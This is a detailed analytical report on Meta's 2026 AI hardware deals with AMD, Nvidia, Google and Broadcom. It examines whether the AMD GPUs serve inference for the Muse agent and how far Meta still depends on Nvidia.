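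Huang also argued that Nvidia's GPUs keep their value because improvements to its software benefit old GPUs as well as new ones. A buyer can move the GPUs to other work as its needs change.

### Buying from everyone because chips are scarce

Santosh Janardhan, Meta's infrastructure chief, gave some support to a simpler explanation when he told reporters on 24 February that Meta was building on a scale that required several suppliers. He said "all of the chip makers" would have "a seat at the table". Reuters, which reported his remarks, described an industry scrambling for scarce supply. It also reported that Meta had been in talks with Google about using its tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips Google designs for itself.

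Matt Britzman of Hargreaves Lansdown, an investment platform, said Meta was doing "whatever it takes" to stop a lack of chips from holding back its plans. ABI Research, a market research firm, reported that Nvidia was selling as many chips as it could produce, so customers were looking for other suppliers. The firm thought AMD had benefited from reserving capacity at the chip manufacturer TSMC.

Nvidia's call supports this account. Kress expected supplies of Nvidia's most advanced products to stay tight, and said cloud companies had sold much of their capacity even on its six-year-old GPUs. When supply is this tight, a GPU that Meta can install this year may be more useful to it than a better one that arrives next year.

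A second supplier helps less if it depends on the same factories as the first. TSMC makes chips for both AMD and Nvidia, although not all on the same production lines. According to Shan and colleagues, AMD makes the MI455X's compute chiplets with TSMC's newer 2-nanometre process, while competing AI chips use a 3-nanometre one. But both companies need the newest generation of HBM, which only a few firms make. AMD has already dropped a second layer of cheaper memory from the MI455X, and Shan and colleagues think the memory shortage is probably the reason. Su warned in February that tight supply chains could affect the schedule.

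Electricity may be as scarce as chips. Kress said that every data centre was short of power and that customers therefore chose hardware for its performance per watt. If Meta can buy more GPUs than it can power, a second supplier helps only if its racks do at least as much work with the same electricity. A shortage of chips alone also does not explain why Meta ordered a special version, since a company that only needed chips quickly could have taken the standard MI455X.

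### Doubts that AMD can deliver

Valle called the agreement one of the year's most significant AI infrastructure partnerships but doubted whether it would deliver, more because of software than manufacturing. A chip maker has to write, test and keep updating the programs that let customers use its hardware, and Valle thought competing with CUDA would be "a mammoth task" for AMD and take a long time. A longer version of the analysis in Verdict (2026) also described AMD's decades as the underdog against Intel. That comparison is somewhat encouraging, since Meta has now installed millions of AMD's CPUs.

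Britzman worried about the scale. He told Reuters that, beyond designing a competitive chip, manufacturing, installing and supporting it in such volumes was "a new test". His firm had Nvidia on its list of five shares to watch in 2026, and he described Nvidia as "the clear top dog".

In July, two days after AMD launched Helios, Shan and colleagues reported more specific problems, including that AMD was struggling to increase production of the rack. Its compute trays contain many loose cables, which make assembly harder. Nvidia had similar trouble with an earlier rack and removed the cables from Vera Rubin, but too late for AMD to copy the change. Signals between AMD's GPUs and the switches also weaken in the rack's copper wiring, so most of the links need retimers, small chips that clean up a signal and send it on. Each rack needs more than 550 retimers, which technicians have to tune during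 assembly.

SemiAnalysis, which sells its research, had once given AMD no chance of closing the gap with Nvidia. Shan and colleagues now gave AMD a "great chance" if it fixed the rack and provided its own programmers with enough GPUs to test their software.

Ma and colleagues, also at SemiAnalysis, worried instead that AMD might deliver exactly what Meta ordered and still lose later business. They wrote that Meta's recommendation teams chose the half-size chip before the company formed TBD Lab, which builds its leading models, and that TBD Lab has no interest in the chip and would much rather have Nvidia's Rubin. They predicted that the choice would "nuke AMD's volume at Meta" unless AMD persuaded Meta to take the standard version, which they thought TBD Lab might consider. Zuckerberg had told his engineers that new systems must work for the whole business, and the half-size chip does not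 meet that requirement if Ma and colleagues are right.

### Doubts that the chips would have sold without the shares

Britzman also thought that having to give up a 10 per cent stake suggested AMD "could be struggling to generate organic demand". He pointed out that Nvidia does not need to offer shares to find buyers. Carroll also raised the possibility that the deal "took extra incentive to close", but thought the shares could give both companies a reason to make it work.

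Rick Heitzmann, a venture investor at FirstMark, was harsher on CNBC. *Meta deal ‘wildly concerning’ for AMD stock, says Rick Heitzmann* (Khan, 2026) quotes him as saying that "no one's really sure how much is a promise, how much is a commitment". He called the deal "circular commerce", in which suppliers and customers finance one another, and warned that it could collapse if AI spending slowed. AMD's regulatory filing addresses part of his first complaint, since it commits Meta to the first gigawatt. But even the total price was uncertain, with Reuters reporting up to $60 billion and other outlets more than $100 billion.

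Huang had mocked a nearly identical deal between AMD and OpenAI in October 2025. Keegan's article *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang throws shade at OpenAI-AMD deal* reports his surprise that AMD would "give away 10% of the company before they even built it". Su said in February that the MI450 "would have done well" at Meta without such an agreement. Both had an obvious interest in their answers, and because the deal included the shares, it cannot show what Meta would have bought without them.

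### What to expect if each reading is right

Few of these commentators made explicit forecasts. Apart from Ma and colleagues' prediction about AMD's sales, the entries below follow from the arguments themselves.

| Reading | Meta's later purchases | Use of the AMD chips | Prices Meta pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining power | Nvidia stays the main supplier; AMD gets enough orders to remain a believable threat | Any work that Meta could otherwise give to Nvidia | Nvidia offers Meta better terms |
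| Division of labour | AMD's orders grow with inference, Nvidia's with training | High-volume inference, with little or no training | Routine inference gets cheaper; Nvidia still charges a premium for training hardware |
| Scarcity | Meta buys from anyone with chips, including Google, and becomes choosier when supply improves | Whatever work is waiting when the racks arrive | High from every supplier until the shortage ends |
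| AMD falls short | Later gigawatts come late or not at all, and Nvidia gains the orders | A narrow range, such as recommendation | Nvidia has little reason to cut prices |
| The shares sold the chips | Meta orders enough to earn more shares, and loses interest if they lose their value | Secondary to meeting the warrant's conditions | Close to the normal price in cash, with a rebate in shares |

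## Is the AMD capacity really for inference?

Commentators who expected Meta to train models on Nvidia's chips and run them on AMD's relied heavily on Zuckerberg's phrase "efficient inference compute". That phrase can now be partly checked against events since February. AMD has described some of the work its GPUs do at Meta, and Meta has launched an assistant of a kind that would need large-scale inference.

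### One clause in Zuckerberg's statement

Zuckerberg did not say what proportion of the GPUs Meta would use for inference, or that it would reserve any for that purpose. A company planning to split the chips evenly between training and inference could have used the same phrase.

Elsewhere in its announcement, Meta wrote that it wanted "diverse partners to support different workloads". So Meta may well plan to give different partners different work, but it did not say which partner would get which work.

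AMD described the purpose more broadly. In its February release, AMD (2026) mentioned developing models as well as deploying them. In its July post, AMD gave the plainest official description of what the hardware is for, writing that the two companies were designing gigawatt-scale systems "to accelerate large-scale AI training and inference". By October, Su was vaguer. In *AMD Bets $1 Billion On Meta*, Lilly (2026) quotes her as describing the Instinct GPUs only as "supporting its AI workloads".

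Some press coverage overstated Zuckerberg's claim. The day after the deal, Tom's Hardware wrote that he had "clarified" that Meta would "primarily" use the AMD hardware for inference and personal superintelligence. "Primarily" was the site's word. Zuckerberg had not said how much of the hardware would be used for inference, and he had mentioned personal superintelligence as a goal rather than as a use for the chips.

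In the same article, Jon Peddie predicted that AMD might become Meta's main partner for certain inference workloads. His prediction concerns how much of Meta's inference AMD would handle, while "primarily" describes how much of AMD's hardware would do inference. AMD's GPUs could generate most of the stickers in Meta's apps and still spend most of their time training ranking models.

"Inference" also covers more than chat. When someone opens Instagram, a trained model performs inference to score the posts that the app might show. Meta did this on an enormous scale long before it had a chat assistant. If Meta uses the AMD GPUs to choose posts and advertisements, Zuckerberg's use of the word is accurate, but most readers of his statement would have pictured a chat assistant.

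### What Meta has done with earlier AMD GPUs

Meta's use of Instinct GPUs began with the MI300X, which AMD launched in late 2023. In October 2024, Su told investors that Meta was serving all live traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, then its largest language model, from MI300X GPUs. Memory helps explain the choice. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 810 GB, which fits in the 1,536 GB of a server with eight MI300Xs but not in the 640 GB of a server with eight of Nvidia's H100s, the usual choice at the time.

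This is the best precedent for Zuckerberg's claim, because Meta was using AMD's GPUs to run a large language model for the public. AMD now treats the MI300X as the start of the partnership and says it gave both companies experience running Instinct GPUs at very large scale.

Meta then used the next generation of AMD GPUs for training. AMD wrote that the MI350 series "extended the partnership into AI training", including the training of ranking and recommendation models. The word "extended" implies that Meta had done little or no training on the MI300X. This expansion from inference into training suggests that Meta did not see AMD as a supplier for inference only.

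The training work also seems to have been substantial. According to *AMD 宣布向 Meta 投资 10 亿美元深化 AI 基础设施合作* (杨, 2026), the companies worked together on large-scale training with the MI350X and tuned recommendation models for the chip. They also improved AMD's ROCm software, the AI framework PyTorch, and Triton, a language for writing GPU programs. Companies rarely do this much engineering for work they don't plan to repeat.

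However, training a recommendation model is different from training the model behind an assistant. A recommendation model learns from what people click, watch and skip, and its owner has to keep retraining it as new posts appear and tastes change. A GPU can be good at this and still be a poor choice for training a leading language model. Neither AMD nor Meta has said that AMD GPUs trained any of the Muse models.

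AMD most recently described Meta's use of its chips on 27 October 2026, when it announced that it would buy Meta shares. According to Dina, AMD said that Meta was using Instinct GPUs in production for training and for ranking and recommendation. AMD did not mention running a language model for users, although it would have had good reason to advertise that. The omission is only weak evidence that Meta has stopped doing so, because the announcement was short and the list in 杨's version ends with the Chinese equivalent of "and so on".

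AMD has not broken down the "hundreds of megawatts" of older GPUs by generation or by job. They are probably a small part of Meta's total capacity. In October, *Muse Wonder*, a podcast interview with Zuckerberg and Wang (Cheeky Pint, 2026), described Meta as scaling its AI infrastructure past five gigawatts. If that figure is right, 500 megawatts of AMD GPUs would be at most a tenth of the total.

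### The first Helios racks

The deal itself concerns newer hardware, most of which has yet to arrive. In July AMD said that Meta had early access to Helios and that engineers from both companies were testing it. By 27 October Meta had installed its first Helios systems and was still testing. AMD did not give a date for the wider rollout or the number of systems, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Says Meta Is Testing Helios Systems* (2026).

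AMD's language changed a little over the following week. On its earnings call of 3 November, Su named Meta among five customers that had brought their first Helios racks online, along with Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Kovar reports that she said customers were "running their latest models and workloads on Helios". She was speaking of all five together, so we can't tell from her remark what Meta was running, or whether any of it was for users.

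The type of GPU in Meta's racks is also uncertain. AMD was shipping the standard MI455X by then, but in October it still described the custom MI450 as a future deployment, and Kovar's account of the November call does not mention the custom chip. The simplest explanation is that Meta's first racks hold standard GPUs and the custom version will follow, but AMD has not confirmed this.

Which chip Meta is buying matters for the inference claim because the standard MI455X suits a language model much better than the half-size chip that SemiAnalysis described, which Meta's recommendation teams reportedly chose. If Meta were buying standard GPUs in large numbers, it would be more likely to want them for Muse. A few racks for testing would be weak evidence either way, since Meta would need more than 4,000 to fill the first gigawatt.

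Most of the first gigawatt will probably arrive in 2027. Su expected Helios deployments to rise substantially in the last quarter of 2026, and an analyst on the November call asked about roughly 3 gigawatts of deployments planned for 2027 across AMD's customers. Meta's full gigawatt will be a smaller share of its capacity once installed than it would be today. Meta is building four clusters of more than a gigawatt each and aimed to nearly double its total capacity during 2026, according to *AMD砸67亿入股Meta！首批Helios系统已安装测试* (孙, 2026).

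AMD sells Helios as a machine for inference. At the July launch, AMD (2026) made "inference tokens per dollar" its main selling point. Zuckerberg's phrase "efficient inference compute" closely matches this pitch, but fits AMD's account of Meta's current GPU workloads less well.

### Muse and the demand for inference

Zuckerberg's remark also implied that Meta would soon need a great deal of inference. The main test of that forecast is Meta's agent, Muse, which became available in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. Muse can browse the web, handle email and book travel. It keeps working after the user closes the app, and asks for permission before it sends an email or makes a payment.

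On Meta's earnings call of 21 October, Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people had set up Muse in about six weeks. 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), an abridged and AI-assisted Chinese translation of the call, adds that about 25 per cent of them use it on any given day, which comes to about 2.5 million people. Zuckerberg also said that this level was more than twice that of Threads, Meta's text-based social network, when it started. In the translation, the comparison is about how many people keep using the product, though Osmonbekov puts it next to the number of users. The translation must be right, since Threads had 100 million sign-ups in its first week.

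An agent with 2.5 million daily users could already use GPUs heavily. The table gives a rough estimate based on two earlier examples: a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, which would need 60 trillion tokens of use to match the compute used in training, and a travel request that takes 40,000 tokens. It applies them to Muse with its current number of users and to a service with a billion users, a quarter of them active each day.

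| People using the agent each day | Requests per person | Tokens a day | Time for inference to match training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 1 | 100 billion | 600 days |
| 2.5 million | 10 | 1 trillion | 60 days |
| 250 million | 1 | 10 trillion | 6 days |
| 250 million | 10 | 100 trillion | 14 hours |

Meta replaces its models quickly. In the months before the call, it had released Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3 and then Muse Wonder, its most capable model. If each user made one request a day, inference on a model would use less computation than training it did, because Meta would retire the model long before 600 days had passed. At ten requests a day, inference could use more than training even now. With a billion users, it would easily use more in both cases. Meta has not published the real number of tokens, so the table can only show how much the result depends on growth that has not happened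 yet.

Zuckerberg said on the call that Meta was planning for that growth by building enough capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years. He also said that Muse takes a lot of computing to run, and 孙 reports that he gave this as one reason Meta had not yet launched it worldwide. A shortage of computing was thus already limiting the product six weeks after launch. This supports the companies' argument that Meta needs more capacity for inference, but it does not show that the capacity should come from AMD.

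Zuckerberg's remedy was mostly to make Muse cheaper to run. According to 东方财富网, he expected its computing efficiency to improve more than tenfold within a year. 孙 describes the same target as cutting the computing cost per unit of service to less than a tenth, and lists three ways to do it: using computers when they would otherwise be idle, switching to more efficient models, and optimising inference. The list does not include new hardware, although 孙 notes that AMD and Meta are also working on the custom GPU and its software.

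Better hardware could contribute only modestly to this target. If Helios really delivered 30 per cent more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's rack, and Meta moved all of Muse to it, the computing cost of each task would fall by 23 per cent. Meta would still need to find a further improvement of about 7.7 times elsewhere to reach a tenfold improvement.

Even a tenfold improvement in efficiency would leave Meta short of capacity if Muse grew as planned, from 10 million users to a billion. With a hundred times as many users, each using it as much as today's users do, Muse would still need ten times as much computing as it does now. People who find an agent useful will probably also give it more to do.

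Muse is not the only source of demand. On the same call, Zuckerberg described training as a large fixed cost and said that a company with leading models should take on as much high-margin inference work as it can. Meta has started to sell its models to other businesses through an enterprise platform. But Zuckerberg also said that Meta was developing a model larger than Muse Wonder, so its need for training hardware is growing too. He said one of Meta's main advantages was that the same computing capacity could serve many parts of the business, which is a reason not to set aside any supplier's GPUs for one kind of work.

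The dates make it unlikely that anyone designed the custom GPU specifically for Muse. Zuckerberg said that Muse took about eight months from whiteboard idea to finished product, so work began around January 2026. Meta signed the AMD agreement in February and, as Ma and colleagues reported, its recommendation teams had chosen the chip earlier. Zuckerberg had published his vision of a personal assistant by then and could reasonably expect to need inference for it, but the engineers who specified the chip could not have known how Muse would use it.

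### What runs Muse today

Muse needs GPUs or similar chips to run its models, and CPUs to load web pages and run the agent's other tools. Meta does the CPU work in virtual machines, sealed-off portions of a server that each behave like a separate computer. The agent can therefore keep working when the user's phone is off, and a program it runs for one person can't read another person's files.

AMD's known contribution to Muse is CPUs. According to 孙, AMD said in October that its EPYC processors support the dedicated computers on which Muse browses, runs code and uses other tools. The companies have not said how many processors these computers use or from which generation. In July Meta was still validating the newest generation, code-named Venice, in its laboratories.

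CPU work of this kind is growing across the industry. On AMD's November call, Su said that cloud companies had added significant EPYC capacity for personal and business agents, which she called "the next killer app for CPUs in the cloud". So AMD already has a part in Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence" through its CPUs, which do work such as loading web pages. That work is not inference, and it is separate from the 6 gigawatts of GPUs in the February agreement.

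The companies have said much less about which GPUs run the Muse models. Dina notes that Meta runs its AI services on chips from both Nvidia and AMD, but doesn't say how the work is split between them. Nvidia probably supplies most of the GPUs for Muse. It is Meta's main supplier, its February agreement covers inference as well as training, and Ma and colleagues report that the lab behind Meta's leading models prefers Nvidia's chips.

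In October, Zuckerberg called AMD "a key partner in building out the compute that's running our frontier models". "Running" suggests inference, and "frontier models" means the most capable ones. This is the best sign since February that AMD hardware helps serve them. But servers with Nvidia or AMD GPUs also need CPUs, and "compute" could refer to AMD's CPUs. He almost certainly didn't mean Helios, which Meta was still testing.

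There is also some technical evidence. According to 杨, AMD had its Instinct GPUs ready to run Muse Spark Open, a model whose parameters anyone can download, on the day Meta released it. So at least one Muse model works on Instinct GPUs. But chip makers commonly support popular open models so that customers can use them, and this support does not mean that Meta runs its own service on Instinct GPUs.

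The share of Muse's inference that AMD GPUs handle is therefore unknown. It could be zero, or it could be large for some of the smaller models.

### What Meta would have to disclose

Zuckerberg's claim is plausible. Meta has used AMD GPUs to run a large language model before, AMD designed Helios with inference in mind, and Muse needs more capacity than Meta can yet provide. The stronger claim that Meta will use the AMD GPUs *primarily* for inference lacks similar support. In 2026, AMD has described training as one of the uses of its GPUs at Meta, and has named ranking and recommendation more often than any other application.

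If SemiAnalysis is right about the custom chip, Meta will probably use much of the first gigawatt for ranking and recommendation. The deal could then meet one of Zuckerberg's two aims without meeting the other, as the table shows.

| Main use of the AMD GPUs | Is it inference? | Does it help to deliver personal superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Running the models behind Muse | Yes | Directly |
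| Choosing posts and advertisements | Yes | Mainly by earning money to pay for Muse |
| Training ranking models | No | Mainly by earning money to pay for Muse |
| Training Muse models | No | Yes, by improving the assistant |

Advertising brought Meta $63.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Zuckerberg told investors that profits from the main business would pay for Muse's expansion in the short term. That financial connection matters, but if it is enough to count, then almost anything Meta buys helps to deliver personal superintelligence.

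Meta could settle the matter by publishing how many GPU-hours (one GPU working for one hour) its AMD hardware spends on each of the four uses. The figures would have to cover a period after the wider rollout, because test racks run whatever the engineers want to test. They would also have to separate the trial answers a model generates during training from answers to users. Otherwise Meta could say that a GPU was doing inference when it spent all day helping to train the next Muse model.

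AMD could also help with a smaller disclosure, the memory capacity of the custom MI450, which would let outsiders check SemiAnalysis's report. A figure near 432 GB would make large language models a likely use, while 144 GB would suggest recommendation. Meta could also name one service that runs on the chip.

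## How far does Meta still depend on Nvidia?

Nvidia is Meta's main supplier of AI chips and will almost certainly remain so once AMD has delivered the gigawatt that Meta has committed to buy. Zuckerberg's remark about diversifying can still be true, because Meta can buy more from Nvidia every year and yet rely on it for a smaller share of its chips if its purchases from others grow faster. By December 2026 Meta was also using chips from AMD and Google and developing its own with Broadcom. How much those suppliers reduce Meta's reliance on Nvidia depends on how much Meta has actually ordered from them, and for what work.

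### The Nvidia agreement of 17 February

In its announcement, Meta described a multi-year partnership with Nvidia to equip data centres for training, inference and "our core business", but gave no price or number of chips. The Stack noted that the two companies said only that the deal covered "millions" of Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. Blackwell was the generation Nvidia was selling at the time, and Rubin is its successor. The companies did not say how many of these GPUs Meta had to buy, so there is no published figure to compare with the committed first gigawatt in the AMD deal.

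Outside estimates of the agreement's value differ widely. Intelligibberish's *Meta Locks In Millions of Nvidia Chips in Unprecedented AI Deal* (2026) reported that Ben Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, put it at tens of billions of dollars. The Next Platform had guessed $110 billion to $167 billion. For two million GPUs to cost less than $100 billion, Meta would have to pay under $50,000 for each, including its share of the CPUs, switches and racks. That price is possible for Blackwell but would be low for Rubin, since AMD's price works out to $50,000 to $60,000 per GPU.

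The agreement also covers products other than GPUs. Meta will run Nvidia's Grace CPUs, which Nvidia usually sells alongside its GPUs, in servers that have no GPUs. Intelligibberish described Meta as the first company to do this at scale. SiliconANGLE's *Meta agrees to buy millions more AI chips from Nvidia* (2026) reported that Meta would buy about as many Grace CPUs as GPUs. That looks doubtful, because The Stack reported that the companies used the word "millions" only for GPUs.

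Meta has also adopted Spectrum-X, Nvidia's version of Ethernet, the standard technology for linking computers. Meta said it was using Spectrum-X "across its infrastructure footprint", which seems to cover more than its racks with Nvidia GPUs. Neither company said whether Nvidia's switches would also connect AMD's racks. Helios comes with AMD's own networking chips, but Ethernet is an open standard, so AMD's and Nvidia's equipment should work together.

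Meta uses Nvidia's Confidential Computing to add AI features to private messages on WhatsApp. The technology protects data while a processor is working on it, so that even the company running the server can't read it. To move those features to AMD's GPUs, Meta would need protection it trusted as much on those chips.

Meta's reliance on Nvidia therefore grew in February in ways that GPU counts don't measure. According to Converge Digest's *Meta and NVIDIA Deepen Co-Design Across CPUs, GPUs and AI Networking*, standardising on Nvidia's racks concentrates Meta's supply in one company but lets Meta deploy equipment sooner. The choice of chip affects a building's power distribution, cooling and network, so a company that adds a second chip design has to do much of that engineering twice.

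### Two agreements in one week

Meta announced the Nvidia partnership first, but it had been negotiating with AMD for months. On AMD's February call, Su said the Meta deal was "still very, very much in the works" in November 2025, when AMD set its long-term financial targets. So when Meta signed with Nvidia, it probably knew roughly what it would get from AMD.

Harsh Kumar of the investment bank Piper Sandler asked Su whether AMD had won a "bake off" against other companies. She described a collaboration, saying she and Zuckerberg had spent time matching AMD's plans to Meta's. Su had good reason not to describe a contest over price, but if her account is right, Meta never treated AMD and Nvidia as rivals for this order.

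Signing both agreements made sense because Meta expected to need more chips than either company would supply. Meta could install Nvidia's Blackwell racks straight away, while AMD's new GPUs would not ship until the second half of the year. Only one of the six gigawatts in the AMD deal was binding, so Meta could sign without deciding how much it would eventually buy from each company. If Nvidia's Rubin chips turned out to be late or expensive, Meta could buy more from AMD.

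AMD also offered Meta influence over its future chips, which Nvidia apparently did not. The Stack pointed out that Meta and AMD had agreed to align their plans for future hardware. Nvidia and Meta agreed to tune AI models together, but there was no suggestion that Meta would influence Nvidia's next chips. Dina reported that AMD has since said its work with Meta will help shape the MI500, the generation after the MI450.

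Meta has limited flexibility to switch between its two suppliers, though. Su said AMD and Meta were planning together which data centres the racks would go into, so Meta makes part of the choice between AMD and Nvidia when it fits out a building, months before any racks arrive.

### Two meanings of "diversify"

Suppose a company has five gigawatts of AI chips, 4.5 of them from Nvidia, and doubles its capacity by buying another three gigawatts from Nvidia and two from other suppliers. The amount of Nvidia hardware rises by two thirds, to 7.5 gigawatts, but Nvidia's share falls from 90 per cent to 75. Its share falls whenever it supplies a smaller proportion of the new capacity than of the old, however much it sells.

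A lower Nvidia share doesn't necessarily make Meta safer. AMD wrote in its July account of the partnership that a mix of hardware lets Meta match each workload with a suitable chip while keeping all its equipment busy (台灣產經新聞網, *從EPYC到Helios，AMD與Meta攜手擴展AI的未來*, 2026). These aims can conflict, as they did with the special GB200 that Meta ordered for recommendation.

If Meta gives each supplier a separate job, it will depend on each of them for that job. Suppose Meta used AMD's GPUs to choose posts and advertisements, and Nvidia's to train its Muse models. A delay at Nvidia would hold up the next Muse model as much as before, even if Nvidia's share of Meta's chips had fallen to half. SemiAnalysis's report on the custom chip describes a similar arrangement.

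Diversification could mean that Meta spreads its spending across suppliers, or that it has a substitute for Nvidia in its most important work. Meta's purchases can only show whether it is doing the first.

### AMD's share at one gigawatt and at six

Meta has not published how much of its capacity comes from each supplier, but a few figures allow a rough estimate. The *Cheeky Pint* interview in October described Meta's AI infrastructure as passing five gigawatts, and Meta aimed to nearly double its total capacity in 2026. If both figures cover the same equipment, Meta added about 2.5 gigawatts during the year. Very little of that can have come from the February agreement with AMD, because Meta was still testing its first Helios racks in late October. Nvidia probably supplied most of it, so Meta's dependence on Nvidia may well have increased in 2026, even though Meta announced that year that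 it was diversifying.

Meta's full order from AMD, spread over five years, comes to 1.2 gigawatts a year, or about half of what Meta added in 2026. The committed gigawatt equals about five months of growth at Meta's 2026 pace.

To compare AMD's order with Nvidia's, we have to convert Nvidia's "millions" of GPUs into gigawatts. A Helios rack draws about 3.3 kilowatts per GPU, including its CPUs and switches, and a Rubin rack probably draws a similar amount. Blackwell racks draw less, perhaps 2 kilowatts per GPU. Two million GPUs at 2 kilowatts each would need 4 gigawatts, and three million at 3.3 kilowatts each would need about 10 gigawatts.

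The last two rows of the table use these figures and also include one gigawatt of Meta's own chips and 375 megawatts of Google's, although Meta had not signed a deal for the Google chips by early December.

| AMD's share of... | If Meta buys 1 GW | If Meta buys 6 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity added in five years at the 2026 pace (12.5 GW) | 8% | 48% |
| Total capacity, if Meta reaches 20 GW | 5% | 30% |
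| Total capacity, if Meta reaches 30 GW | 3% | 20% |
| New chip orders, with 4 GW from Nvidia | 16% | 53% |
| New chip orders, with 10 GW from Nvidia | 8% | 35% |

The table leaves out AMD's older GPUs, which would raise AMD's share of total capacity by no more than 3 percentage points. The 53 per cent figure is the least likely because it assumes that Meta takes everything AMD has offered until 2031 and orders nothing from Nvidia beyond the February agreement, yet Meta announced in October that it wanted more from Nvidia. AMD's share could also be lower than any figure here, because Zuckerberg's "tens of gigawatts" is vague.

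The committed first gigawatt of AMD chips would cost $17 billion, about half of the $34.9 billion that 孙 says Meta spent on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026. Meta's contractual commitments rose by $107 billion in the first quarter, when it signed both agreements, according to an AI-written summary of its results on the site Belcourt. If that increase includes the whole AMD gigawatt, AMD accounts for 16 per cent of it. The rest did not all go to Nvidia, because the increase also covers multi-year cloud contracts.

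AMD is supplying about a tenth of Meta's new chips, counting only what Meta has committed to buy. It would become a supplier on Nvidia's scale only if Meta took most of the optional five gigawatts, and Meta could easily drop those orders if it had to slow its spending.

### The rest of the portfolio

Meta's other suppliers could take work from AMD as well as from Nvidia. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

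| Hardware | Known work at Meta | Agreed or in use | Only planned or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | Training and inference, including Muse | "Millions" of Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, with no published minimum | More Vera Rubin systems for Muse |
| AMD GPUs | Training, ranking and recommendation | 1 GW, plus hundreds of megawatts of older GPUs | 5 GW more |
| MTIA | Ranking and recommendation | More than 1 GW in development with Broadcom | Generative inference on later chips |
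| Google TPUs | Inference | Some in production | A 375 MW lease and a separate Google Cloud deal |
| Nvidia's Arm-based CPUs | Servers without GPUs | Grace | More Vera CPUs, for agents |
| AMD's EPYC CPUs | Most core services, and tools for Muse | Millions installed | Wide use of Venice, then Verano |

### MTIA and Broadcom

Meta designs the MTIA chips itself, and Broadcom helps prepare the designs for manufacturing. When Meta announced the Nvidia partnership, SiliconANGLE thought it raised doubts about this programme. A company that expected its own chips to take over soon would have less reason to order millions from someone else. But Meta's needs were growing so fast that it could use both. According to Belcourt, Meta later disclosed alongside its first-quarter results that it was developing more than a gigawatt of MTIA chips with Broadcom. That is at least as much as it has committed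 to buy from AMD, and it counts against Gil Luria's view that AMD would gain at Broadcom's expense.

The gigawatt is still in development, however, and new chips often arrive late. MTIA also can't replace Nvidia's chips for every task. The MTIA 300 does ranking and recommendation, the same work that SemiAnalysis expects Meta to give the custom AMD GPU. If SemiAnalysis is right, the two chips will compete mainly with each other at first. Nvidia would face little competition from either company's chips in language models until Meta was running the MTIA 450 and 500, its later chips for generative inference, at scale.

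### Google's TPUs

When Meta signed with AMD in February, Reuters had reported only that Meta was in talks about using Google's TPUs. On 22 October, Tom's Hardware reported in *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* that Meta was using TPUs to serve AI models in production, through a new version of the inference program SGLang. That is more than a trial, but production use could involve anywhere from a few hundred chips to a hundred thousand.

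Google and Meta have also released TorchTPU, which lets programs written in PyTorch run on TPUs with few changes, according to InfoQ's *Google and Meta Open-Source TorchTPU to Bring Native PyTorch Support* (2026). Meta's help with that work suggests it plans more than a short experiment with TPUs.

Much larger orders may follow. Faisal (2026), in *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs*, relayed a Bloomberg report of 2 December that Meta was close to a five-year lease with Crux AI, a company backed by the investment firm Blackstone and Google's parent, Alphabet. The lease would cost tens of billions of dollars and cover about 375 megawatts of TPUs, out of the 500 megawatts that Crux aims to rent out in 2027. Meta was also close to a separate deal with Google Cloud that could be worth tens of billions. Bloomberg's sources said the terms of both deals could still change.

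If the Google Cloud deal provided as much capacity as the lease, Meta would have 750 megawatts of TPUs, close to the gigawatt it has committed to take from AMD. Google could then become, within a year of Meta's agreement with AMD, as important an alternative to Nvidia as AMD is.

Even at $20 billion, the lowest figure that fits "tens of billions", the lease would cost $53 billion a gigawatt over five years. AMD's GPUs cost about $17 billion a gigawatt, but the two prices aren't comparable because a lease normally includes the building, its operation and the owner's borrowing costs, and often the electricity. Renting also spreads the cost, which helps a company whose free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) was minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter, according to 孙.

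Crux has asked banks to increase its loan from $22 billion to $29 billion so that it can buy more chips, according to IT之家's *消息称Meta接近达成数百亿美元协议，拟从Crux AI租赁谷歌TPU* (2026). If the banks refuse, Meta might have to wait for some of the capacity even after signing the deal.

The TPU deals make it more believable that Meta wants several suppliers, which is a good sign for AMD, but they also show that AMD is not the only possible second source of inference. Meta can compare Google's chips with AMD's when it decides whether to take the optional five gigawatts.

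### CPUs, where Nvidia is the newcomer

AMD and Nvidia also compete to supply Meta's CPUs, and AMD has the stronger position. Su said in February that EPYC processors ran most core services across Meta's data centres. EPYC uses x86, the instruction set Intel also uses, while Nvidia's Grace and its successor, Vera, use technology from the British chip designer Arm.

The Grace order therefore gives Meta a second supplier of CPUs, for which it relies on AMD. Aaron Rakers of Wells Fargo asked Su about a competitor selling standalone Arm-based CPUs. She answered that the CPU market was "absolutely on fire" and that customers needed "all different types of compute". AMD makes a similar argument for using its GPUs alongside Nvidia's.

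Nvidia's position in CPUs has strengthened since February. Meta and Nvidia spoke then only of the "potential for large-scale deployment" of Vera CPUs in 2027. By October, Meta intended to use more of them for AI agents. The agent in question is Muse, and AMD's known role in it is to supply the EPYC processors on which Muse browses and runs code. But Meta is also a lead customer for AMD's Venice, the sixth generation of EPYC, and has worked with AMD on Verano, a version modified for particular workloads. When Su announced Verano, she stressed its performance per watt.

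These CPU purchases affect how far Meta depends on each company, because a CPU shortage could stop an agent from working even if Meta had plenty of GPUs.

### More Nvidia hardware for Muse

On 26 October 2026, the day before AMD announced its first Helios racks at Meta, Nvidia announced a wider partnership with Meta on Muse. Nvidia wrote that the Muse models and agents "leverage NVIDIA's infrastructure", which confirms that at least part of Muse runs on Nvidia hardware. The two companies plan to work on the speed and cost of training and inference.

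The commitment to buy more is loosely worded. Meta "intends to expand the deployment" of Nvidia hardware, including Vera Rubin systems and Vera CPUs, but the announcement includes no quantity. It is also unclear from the announcement whether these systems are part of the "millions" of GPUs in the February agreement, so we can't add them to Nvidia's total. Nvidia also agreed to buy $3 billion of Meta shares.

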